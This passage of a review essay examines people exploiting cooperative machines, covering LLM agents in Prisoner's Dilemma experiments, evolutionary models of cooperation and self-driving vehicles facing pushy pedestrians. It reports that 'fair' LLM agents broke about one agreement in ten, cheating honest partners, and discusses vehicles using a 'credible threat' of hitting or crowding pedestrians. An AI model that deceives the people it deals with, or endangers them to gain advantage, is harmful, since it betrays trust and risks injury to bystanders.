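The cooperative agent earned less than the 40 points it would have had if both sides had always defected. An owner who wanted money from these deals would have done better with an agent that never cooperated. The fair agent earned more than the cooperative one but slightly less than the selfish one, even though people cooperated with it far more. If the owner wants both sides to prosper, as a public service might, the selfish agent is clearly the worst of the three and the other two are close.

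### Trusted, liked and exploited

After the game, players rated their partners from −3 to 3. The cooperative agent averaged 1.96 for fairness, the fair agent 1.38 and human partners −0.60. For trustworthiness, the averages were 2.42, 1.45 and −0.59. Players also found both agents more likable than humans. They exploited the cooperative agent even though they considered it fair.

The ratings also help to separate exploitation from distrust. Unlike Karpus and colleagues, Wang and colleagues did not ask players to predict their partner's choice. But people who rate an agent close to the maximum for trustworthiness are unlikely to defect out of fear that it will, so most defections against the cooperative agent were probably exploitation.

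Players rated the cooperative agent as less intelligent (−0.10 on average) than humans (0.65) or the fair agent (0.50). Across the three agent groups, players who thought their partners intelligent cooperated more. Perceived fairness was more weakly linked with cooperation, and trustworthiness had no link once the analysis accounted for the other ratings. Players may have thought the cooperative agent foolish because it never protected itself. They may also have called it stupid afterwards because they had exploited it.

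In the other half of the experiment, players did not know whether their partners were machines, and they rated the cooperative agent about as intelligent as a human. They cooperated with it only six points less than with a human, a difference that was not statistically significant on the more cautious of the two published tests. This fits the idea that people exploit an agent they think is foolish, although not telling players which partners were machines could have narrowed the gap for other reasons.

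### Guesses about other players

Players could also earn 10 yuan by correctly guessing how often the other participants in their group had cooperated. Among players who had faced the cooperative agent, some thought most people would exploit it and others thought most would repay it. Players who had faced the fair agent guessed higher rates of cooperation than those who had faced the cooperative agent, and also higher than players in the human group (*d* = 0.65).

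Wang and colleagues conclude that the fair agent established cooperation as a norm, meaning that players expected it of one another. Players' guesses about how much others would cooperate were the strongest predictor of their own cooperation, but the groups based those guesses on different information. Players in the human group had seen what ten other participants did, including many broken promises, while players in the agent groups had seen only the choices of machines. People cooperated no more with the fair agent than with humans, so the high guesses in the fair-agent group were probably too optimistic.

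Players may also have assumed that others behaved as they did. Someone who exploited the cooperative agent in every round would then guess that most people had done the same, so differences in players' behavior would have caused the differences in their guesses. Even players with similar guesses sometimes treated humans better. Among those who thought that 40% to 60% of others cooperated, players paired with humans cooperated considerably more than players paired with any of the agents.

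Still, people who had faced the same cooperative agent disagreed about how others would treat it. A player who wants to exploit such an agent can easily believe that everyone else wants to as well.

### Whether broken promises help

The fair agents broke about one agreement in ten, and *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* links occasional breaches like these to the highest rates of human cooperation. The evidence is a curve relating each participant's cooperation to how often the agents broke their promises. Based on the published coefficients, cooperation rises to a peak at about 18% of promises broken, then falls and levels off. The rise is small. On the usual reading of such a model, a player who cooperated 30% of the time with agents that never broke a promise would cooperate about 35% of the time at the peak.

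The curve pools all three personas. The cooperative agents are all at zero, along with any fair agents that kept every promise, and the selfish agents are mostly far to the right. The curve's early rise may therefore come from any difference between the fair and cooperative personas, including what the agents wrote. To test the claim, researchers would have to hold the persona and messages constant and randomly vary how many promises the agents broke. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlational.

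Retaliation can't explain the rise either, because players met a new partner in every round. A broken promise could only teach players about agents of that kind. Financially, that should have made them cooperate less, because defecting gains more when the partner is unreliable. If the breaches did help, they must have changed how people saw the agent, perhaps by making it seem less easy to exploit.

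The researchers suggest that people respond to *strong reciprocity*, a willingness to cooperate even at a cost, combined with a readiness to stop when others don't cooperate. When they had agents play each other, the fair ones cooperated less with selfish agents than with the rest. This shows that the fair agents' cooperation is conditional, but not that people responded well to them for that reason.

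Another problem is that the fair and cooperative agents never faced players in the same city, so some of the 13-point difference between them could come from differences between the students. Among players who knew what their partners were, those facing the fair agent played in Xi'an, while the other three groups played in Kunming a month or two later. Among players who weren't told, those facing humans and those facing the fair agent both played in Xi'an and cooperated about equally, which supports the finding that the fair agent can match a human.

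### Agents in a population

An agent that loses money by always cooperating might still be worthwhile if its example made people more cooperative in general. Ten rounds are too few to show this, so researchers have used evolutionary models, in which simulated people copy the strategies of others, usually those who earn more.

Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, modelled a population of people and machines that play one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. Helping a partner costs *c* and gives the partner *b*. *Samaritan* agents help everyone. *Discriminatory* agents help cooperators and refuse defectors, and the model assumes that they can always tell which is which. From time to time, a simulated person compares her earnings with someone else's and copies that player's strategy with probability

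1 / (1 + e<sup>−β × (other's earnings − own earnings)</sup>)

The number β sets how much earnings affect whom a player copies. At β = 0 she copies others half the time regardless of earnings, and at high values she copies almost only those who earn more than she does.

A defector who meets a Samaritan gains *b*, while a cooperator gains only *b* − *c*, so Samaritans give people no material reason to cooperate. But people can copy them, and a defector looking for someone to copy is more likely to find a cooperator when Samaritans are present. Discriminatory agents do whatever the person facing them does, so they don't set this example. They change the earnings instead, since a cooperator gains *b* − *c* from them and a defector gains nothing.

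Suppose there are 100 people and that *b* is 5 and *c* is 1. The model's formulas then imply that ten Samaritans are enough to make cooperation more common than defection, provided β is below about 0.3. At that value, a person copies someone who earns one unit more about 57% of the time. Discriminatory agents tip the balance when

(*M* − 1)(*b* − *c*) > *Nc*

where *M* is the number of agents and *N* the number of people. Here that takes at least 27 agents, but with 27 they succeed at any β above zero, whereas 27 Samaritans fail once β exceeds about 0.6. Booker and colleagues accordingly conclude that Samaritans do more good in slow-moving societies, where earnings have little influence on whom people imitate, and Discriminatory agents in fast-moving ones.

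The published version, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), adds that cooperation increases if people can recognise a machine and ignore how much it earns. A Samaritan surrounded by defectors earns little, so anyone who looks at its earnings has little reason to copy it.

#### Machines obliged to cooperate

The results from a second model are less hopeful. *Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026) announced the model for Michigan State University in February, with a subtitle in which AI agents "override natural human greed". The original paper, *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024), describes a simulation with no human participants. It has 1,024 simulated players over 10,000 generations, and strategies that earn more become more common.

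Players meet in groups of five for a public goods game, in which each can contribute 1 and the computer multiplies the pool by *r*. A player gets back *r*/5 from her own contribution, so she recovers the full amount only if *r* is at least 5. Hintze and Adami replaced some of each player's neighbours with machines and compared three rules for the machines to follow.

Under the first rule, the machines always had to contribute. This made everyone richer but left the simulated players no more cooperative, because a player's own contribution still brought her back only *r*/5. Under the second, players controlled how often the machines around them contributed. They made the machines cooperate and, below the same threshold, went on defecting themselves. Under the third, the machines copied the player. If a share ρ of her four neighbours are machines, her decision to contribute now brings another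 4ρ contributions with it, and it pays when

*r* ≥ 5 / (1 + 4ρ)

With half the neighbours replaced, the threshold falls from 5 to about 1.7.

The first rule seems to contradict the result for Samaritans, but the models differ in what people can learn from machines. Hintze and Adami's players inherit strategies only from other players, so they cannot copy a machine that always contributes. The main model in Fu, Chen and Christakis's *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (2026) also leaves out imitation of machines. It places agents at random among people in a network. If everyone has four neighbours and *b* is twice *c*, agents that repay cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection make cooperation prevail once they fill a third of the positions. Under the same formula, no number of agents that always cooperate is enough. Too many reciprocating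 agents, however, separate cooperative people from one another and stop cooperation from spreading.

The case for unconditional cooperation therefore depends on people imitating machines. The players in China showed little sign of this. They saw the cooperative agent cooperate round after round and still cooperated less than players who faced humans. However, nobody checked how they treated other people afterwards, when the agent's example might have had an effect. All three models also leave out people's tendency to exploit machines more readily than they exploit humans.

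### What the alternatives cost

A conditional agent has to judge whether its partner is cooperating, and it will sometimes be wrong. If it errs with probability *e*, the partner still does better by cooperating as long as (1 − 2*e*)*b* is greater than *c*, where *b* is the benefit of being helped and *c* is what the helper gives up. The agent can be wrong up to 40% of the time when *b* is five times *c*, and up to 25% when *b* is twice *c*. The incentive to cooperate therefore holds even when errors are fairly frequent, but an agent that mistakes a cooperator for a defector punishes someone who did nothing wrong, and that person may stop cooperating in return.

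In a single deal where both sides choose at once, the agent can judge its partner only by messages and reputation. Messages are a poor guide, since people broke more than half of their agreements with every kind of agent. A designer could instead divide a large deal into stages, so that a purchasing agent pays for one delivery before ordering the next. The agent then risks only one stage at a time, but business is slower and involves more paperwork.

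Agents can also influence who deals with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, 1,024 people in 64 networks played a public goods game, in some cases with software agents that intervened in their choice of partners. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% with these agents, which did better than agents playing tit for tat. Unlike the evolutionary models, this experiment involved people. But the method needs a supply of alternative partners and gives the agent some power over who gets left out.

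Another option is to state the agent's limits in advance. The agents that cooperated successfully with people over repeated games announced what they would do and usually punished defection. A purchasing agent might tell a supplier that it will stop ordering after one late delivery. To be believed, it must do so even when the supplier is still worth keeping. A rule about late deliveries doesn't reveal how much the agent would pay, but a seller who learns that it will accept any price up to £100 will ask for £100.

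Letting an agent break its word harms some honest partners, which the comparison of cooperation rates does not show. According to the experts who read the fair agents' reasoning, these agents broke agreements mainly to guard against betrayal or avoid ending up behind. They could not see their partner's choice in advance, so some of the people they let down had kept the agreement and received 10 points instead of 70. If the two sides' choices were unrelated, this happened in about 4% of agreements. At that rate, a firm whose agent made a thousand such agreements would cheat about 40 honest partners, and some of those agreements might be binding contracts.

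The designer can't easily control how often an agent breaks its promises. In simulations with the same fair persona, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke more promises than those running on GPT-4. A more honest design would let the agent decline to promise anything when it doubts its partner, and defect only when it has made no promise. This would protect it equally well against betrayal without deceiving anyone. Wang and colleagues did not test such an agent, so it's unclear whether people would cooperate with it as readily as they did with the one that sometimes lied.

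## Letting a vehicle hold its ground safely

A vehicle that refuses to be exploited may hurt somebody, whereas a bargaining agent that refuses may cost somebody money. But a vehicle that always stops may make no progress, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) describes an automated minibus that ran for several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Once local people had learned that it stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of it. Some pedestrians did so for fun while its passengers were trying to get to work.

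Yielding can endanger passengers as well as delay them. In January 2026 a man in San Francisco spent about six minutes punching the windows of a stopped Waymo and threatening to kill the three people inside. According to Hoodline's *When Waymo's Safest Feature Becomes a Trap* (2026), which draws on a New York Times report, the car drove off only after he had moved far enough away.

### A single decision

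Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, proposed a model of how a vehicle and a pedestrian settle who goes first. In the model, called *Sequential Chicken*, the two approach each other in steps and choose a speed at each one. Later versions measure every loss in seconds, so a crash counts as the number of seconds a person would give up to avoid it.

In the simplest case, a pedestrian and a vehicle are about to reach the same spot at the same moment, and each must choose once whether to go or yield. Whoever yields loses one second. If both go, each loses *U* seconds.

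| Seconds lost (pedestrian, vehicle) | Vehicle yields | Vehicle goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian yields | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Pedestrian goes | 0, 1 | *U*, *U* |

Suppose the vehicle goes with probability *p*. A pedestrian who yields loses one second, and one who goes loses *pU* seconds on average. These losses are equal when *p* = 1/*U*. The same is true for the vehicle, so if each side goes with probability 1/*U*, neither can do better by changing its behaviour. Game theorists call this a *mixed equilibrium*. At *U* = 3, each goes one time in three, and both go one time in nine. At *U* = 100, those rates fall to one in a hundred and one in 10,000. If the vehicle always yields, the pedestrian loses nothing by going, so she always goes.

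In this equilibrium, both sides lose an average of one second. The vehicle would lose the same by always yielding, so on average, going at random leaves the pedestrian a second worse off and gains the vehicle's owner nothing.

The owner gains only if the threat makes pedestrians wait. A vehicle could drive on whenever the pedestrian waits, and brake for most but not all of the people who step out. If it fails to brake for more than one in every *U* of them, a pedestrian who knows this does better to wait, and the vehicle loses no time. Charles Fox, one of the model's inventors, made this argument to a British consultation on automated vehicles, writing that vehicles need a "credible threat" to make any progress but would almost never have to carry it out.

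For a serious crash, *U* might be in the millions. The vehicle would then have to hit only about one in a million of the people who stepped out, but nobody could learn from experience that it differed from a vehicle that always stops. They would have to be told, or read about the victim. The victim might also be someone whom no threat could have deterred, such as a small child or a blind person who did not know the vehicle was there.

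### Approaching step by step

In the full model, the vehicle and the pedestrian start several squares from the crossing point. On each turn, both choose at the same time between SLOW (one square) and FAST (two squares). Both receive the penalty *U* if they are in the last two squares at once. The penalty applies to two squares because a player moving FAST could jump over a single one.

From squares *y* and *x*, the players can reach four new positions: (*y* − 1, *x* − 1), (*y* − 1, *x* − 2), (*y* − 2, *x* − 1) and (*y* − 2, *x* − 2). If we know what each of these is worth to both players, we can treat the current turn as a single game and solve it. The method is therefore recursive, working backwards to the start from the end, where one player has passed or the two have collided.

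A simplified version shows what happens. Suppose the players are level, and that they stay level if they make the same choice. If one slows and the other doesn't, the slower one loses a second and the contest is over. Let *L* be the average loss of a player who is still level at the next step, and *q* the probability that the other player goes fast. Going fast then costs *qL* on average, and slowing costs 1 + (1 − *q*)*L*. These are equal when

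probability of slowing = 1 − *q* = ½ − 1/(2*L*)

The average loss at the current step is then (*L* + 1)/2. We can work out the earlier steps one by one, starting from *L* = *U* at the crossing point.

| Steps from the crossing point | Probability of slowing, *U* = 3 | Probability of slowing, *U* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 8% |
| 5 | 6% | 43% |
| 3 | 17% | 48% |
| 1 | 33% | 49.5% |
| Chance that neither has given way by the end | 16% | 0.4% |

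Both players become more likely to slow as they get closer, and they start slowing earlier when a crash would be worse, but some risk of a collision always remains. The probability of slowing never reaches one half because two players who both slow are still on course to collide, whereas slowing would keep both safe if they made only a single decision.

Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, also consider players who would lose different amounts in a crash. The player with less to lose tends to go first. They note that this can make it rational for somebody in a hurry to buy a heavy car, because other people get out of its way. The most obvious objection to settling priority by threats is that the right of way goes to whoever is more dangerous.

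### A real vehicle and 27 pedestrians

Soni and Fox published the first test of the model with a real automated vehicle in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (April 2026). They limited a small, one-person vehicle to 0.2 metres per second, and slowed the pedestrians in proportion by having them put one foot in every floor tile. Each of the 27 volunteers crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times.

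Every half second, the vehicle's software checked whether the vehicle and the pedestrian were on course to collide. If they were, it chose between full speed and half speed at random, using the model's probabilities for *U* = 100. The software could not stop the vehicle for a pedestrian, but a member of the research team sat on board holding down a switch that cut the power when released. The instructions told participants about this person and said that the vehicle would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to pass first.

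The vehicle and pedestrian were on course to collide in 572 of the 5,773 moments recorded. Pedestrians eventually went first in 57% of these moments and the vehicle in 43%. Soni and Fox found that a *U* of three seconds best matched how often pedestrians slowed down at each distance. The curve fitted well from four metres down to one. Closer than that, the model predicts that pedestrians slow down about half the time, but nearly all of them did.

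The experimenter started the vehicle closer to the crossing point after each crossing the pedestrian won, and further away after each one the pedestrian lost. This produced more close contests but also pushed the results towards an even split, so the 57% doesn't measure how assertive people are with automated vehicles. Soni and Fox also had no comparison group that met a vehicle programmed to always yield, so we can't tell how much progress the vehicle gained by holding its ground.

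The operator on board made only three emergency stops in 540 crossings. The pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. For them, the vehicle was in effect a yielding machine, because they expected somebody to stop it whatever they did. They did this even though the trial's written instructions counted an emergency stop as the pedestrian's death.

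### From a slow trial to the street

Three seconds is very little time to give up to avoid being run over. Soni and Fox would expect people in real traffic to value avoiding a crash at something like millions of seconds. They suggest that participants trusted the operator to step in, and that a collision at such a low speed would hardly have hurt. The model's penalty also applies when both players are in the same square, so the three seconds may reflect how much participants wanted to avoid an uncomfortably close pass.

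Earlier trials support the idea that the time people will give up to avoid a collision depends on how dangerous the situation feels. Camara and Fox report that when pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory, the best fit was also about three seconds. When people met a virtual car in a headset, where a realistic collision could happen, they would give up almost unlimited time to avoid it. Results for the real vehicle matched those for the laboratory walkers rather than the virtual car, so whether a vehicle is real seems to matter less than whether it could do harm.

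A car at 30 km/h moves about 40 times as fast as the trial vehicle, so it would be unsafe to program one on the assumption that pedestrians treat a crash as a three-second loss. The trial also had only one pedestrian at a time, walking in a straight line towards a vehicle that could not steer around her. The general pattern may still carry over, with people giving way more readily as the gap closes. The closest real setting is probably a delivery robot in a pedestrian street, although most delivery robots are also faster than the trial vehicle.

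### Coming close without touching

Because this figure is low, a less violent threat may also work. The same calculation applies to any penalty that outweighs the time lost by waiting, so the penalty need not be a crash. Camara and Fox propose that a vehicle could make pushy pedestrians uncomfortable by entering their personal space, which extends to about 1.2 metres. If a pedestrian finds that discomfort as bad as a three-second delay, and waiting would delay her by one second, the vehicle has to enter her personal space only slightly more than one in three times that she steps out.

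A vehicle that holds its ground should creep forward only while it can still stop before touching anyone. People who know it will stop need not fear injury, but they may still dislike having a bumper close to their knees. Unfortunately, this discomfort probably bothers people who block vehicles for fun very little, while it may greatly bother a frail or anxious person who has started to cross.

In 2019 the Scottish Law Commission published replies to the consultation in which Fox had taken part. One question was whether a vehicle should ever "edge through" pedestrians, at some risk of injury to anyone who doesn't move. Of the 125 who answered, about 60 were strongly against and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with conditions. Several objectors pointed to people who are deaf, blind or unable to move quickly. The charity DeafblindUK would accept edging only if the sensors could stop the vehicle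 before any contact. Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, similarly distinguished moving forward to encourage people to give way from deliberately letting the vehicle touch them.

The law is another obstacle. Camara and Fox point out that if a programmer deliberately gave a vehicle some chance of hitting people, a court might treat a death as premeditated. They consider the legal status of milder penalties unclear, since engineers have almost never designed a product to make the public uncomfortable on purpose.

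### Waymo's change of driving style

The best-known case of a company making its vehicles less yielding is Waymo's effort to make its cars "confidently assertive", which Bindley described in December 2025. Chris Ludwick of Waymo said the change was necessary for the service to grow on San Francisco's busy streets. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. A car may not cross a double yellow line, but it also shouldn't obstruct traffic, and Waymos now go around the truck as a human driver would. One regular passenger once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture, and she avoided taking Waymos downtown until they became more agile.

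These reasons are about keeping traffic moving. Ludwick did not say that people had been exploiting the cars, though a car that spends less time waiting for its turn is also harder to exploit.

Other people were less pleased. A man on a San Francisco crosswalk told Bindley that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo in September 2025 for an illegal U-turn, but California law did not yet let them ticket a car without a driver. One resident had heard from a friend that a Waymo rolled through a stop, though the company says it designs its cars to stop fully.

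The new style may not explain every later incident. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, says the change led to one Waymo hitting a dog and another driving into a police standoff, but offers no evidence for the connection. Pedestrians were also complaining a year before Bindley's article. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports that the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco.

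By late 2026 Waymo was in trouble with regulators over other behaviour. California barred its cars from freeways from 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state acted after cars repeatedly entered active construction zones and one tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning junctions where police direct traffic by hand. They cover all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that the company had finished the update for hand signals but was still working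 on the one for closed lanes. Federal investigators were also looking into Waymos that passed stopped school buses and one that struck a child near a school in January.

None of these reports attributes the incidents to the more assertive style. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan attributes the highway patrol incident to software that did not understand an unusual situation, which a more timid car could have misunderstood too. But the incident does show that a car has to recognise the people to whom it must always give way before it can safely hold its ground.

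Waymo's overall safety record is good. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that its cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. But SFist (2026) summarises a CNN investigation into hundreds of incidents, including alleged failures to yield to pedestrians. Crash statistics omit near misses, such as when a pedestrian jumps back from a crosswalk. To measure the new driving style's effect, researchers would need crash and near-miss rates on the same streets before and after each software update.

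### Other remedies and who pays for them

Cycling UK (2019), a cyclists' organisation, argued that the Highway Code should divide responsibility more fairly between the road users who pose the most danger and those most exposed to it, and that makers should program automated vehicles accordingly. By that standard, a remedy is unfair if it saves time for people in vehicles by putting pedestrians at greater risk or making them take detours.

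#### Cruise control that discourages cut-ins

Some remedies deal with other drivers rather than pedestrians. *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for handling drivers who cut in so closely that the car behind has less than 1.5 seconds before a collision. The system estimates the other driver's style from how she has been driving. If she hesitates, the car speeds up a little to close the gap. If she presses on, it lets her in to avoid a crash or angering her. In simulations, the system improved a measure of safety by up to 79.8% compared with ordinary cruise control.

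The simulated drivers followed the researchers' equations, so the result does not show how people would respond. If the system mistakes a determined driver for a hesitant one, it puts both drivers and anyone near them at risk. It is also unfair because, unlike a conditional cooperator, it shuts out hesitant drivers and gives way to aggressive ones. Drivers who noticed would learn to push harder. The benefit may also be small, since most of the drivers recorded cutting in front of Waymos were already pulling away from them.

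#### Vehicles that nobody can recognise

People can't single out automated cars if they can't recognize them. In the Dutch roadside experiment, a sticker and a fake sensor were enough to make drivers accept shorter gaps, so removing such signs might make drivers wait for longer gaps again. But many robotaxis are recognizable by their sensors and empty driver's seats.

Pedestrians would bear most of the risk of hiding which cars are automated. Someone who thinks a person is driving may look for a nod or a wave that never comes. An article in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International describes simulations in which differences in how automated and human-driven cars behave could cause more crashes while both share the road. Pedestrians would find it harder to allow for those differences if they couldn't tell which cars were automated. They would also have to treat a car that reliably stops as if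 it might not, and so lose one of the main benefits such cars offer them.

#### Barriers

Fences, which Millard-Ball thought governments might put up, reduce the danger to pedestrians but can make them walk farther to cross. At an ordinary walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, a detour of 100 metres to the nearest gap takes 71 seconds, and longer for someone who walks with difficulty. By the model's own measure, that is a long delay to impose on a pedestrian to save a vehicle a few seconds of braking.

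Keeping vehicles away from crowds delays their passengers instead of adding risk for pedestrians, which seems fairer because the passengers are the ones who wanted the trip. In the British consultation, an association of injury lawyers suggested that automated cars could route around places full of pedestrians, and a bus and coach industry group suggested defining places where pedestrians and cyclists have priority. Avoiding crowds does not help a passenger whose destination is in one.

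#### Penalties for obstruction

Several respondents to the consultation, including a taxi company and a law firm, wanted to make it an offence to obstruct an automated vehicle and to use the vehicle's recordings as evidence. The walking and cycling charity Sustrans opposed any new law restricting where people can cross the road. A group of officials responsible for public footpaths added that most rural roads have no pavement, so people have to walk in the road.

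A broad offence would put the burden on all pedestrians, and police might not enforce it evenly. The blog post *The Waymo Problem*, by flyingpenguin, notes that California restricted jaywalking enforcement in 2023 after data pointed to racism in police citations. Recordings wouldn't solve this problem, because they don't show intent.

A narrower offence could cover people who deliberately trap a vehicle or keep blocking it after they have had time to move. It would apply to the man who attacked the Waymo in San Francisco while its passengers could not drive away, but pedestrians could still cross in front of a car that stops for them.
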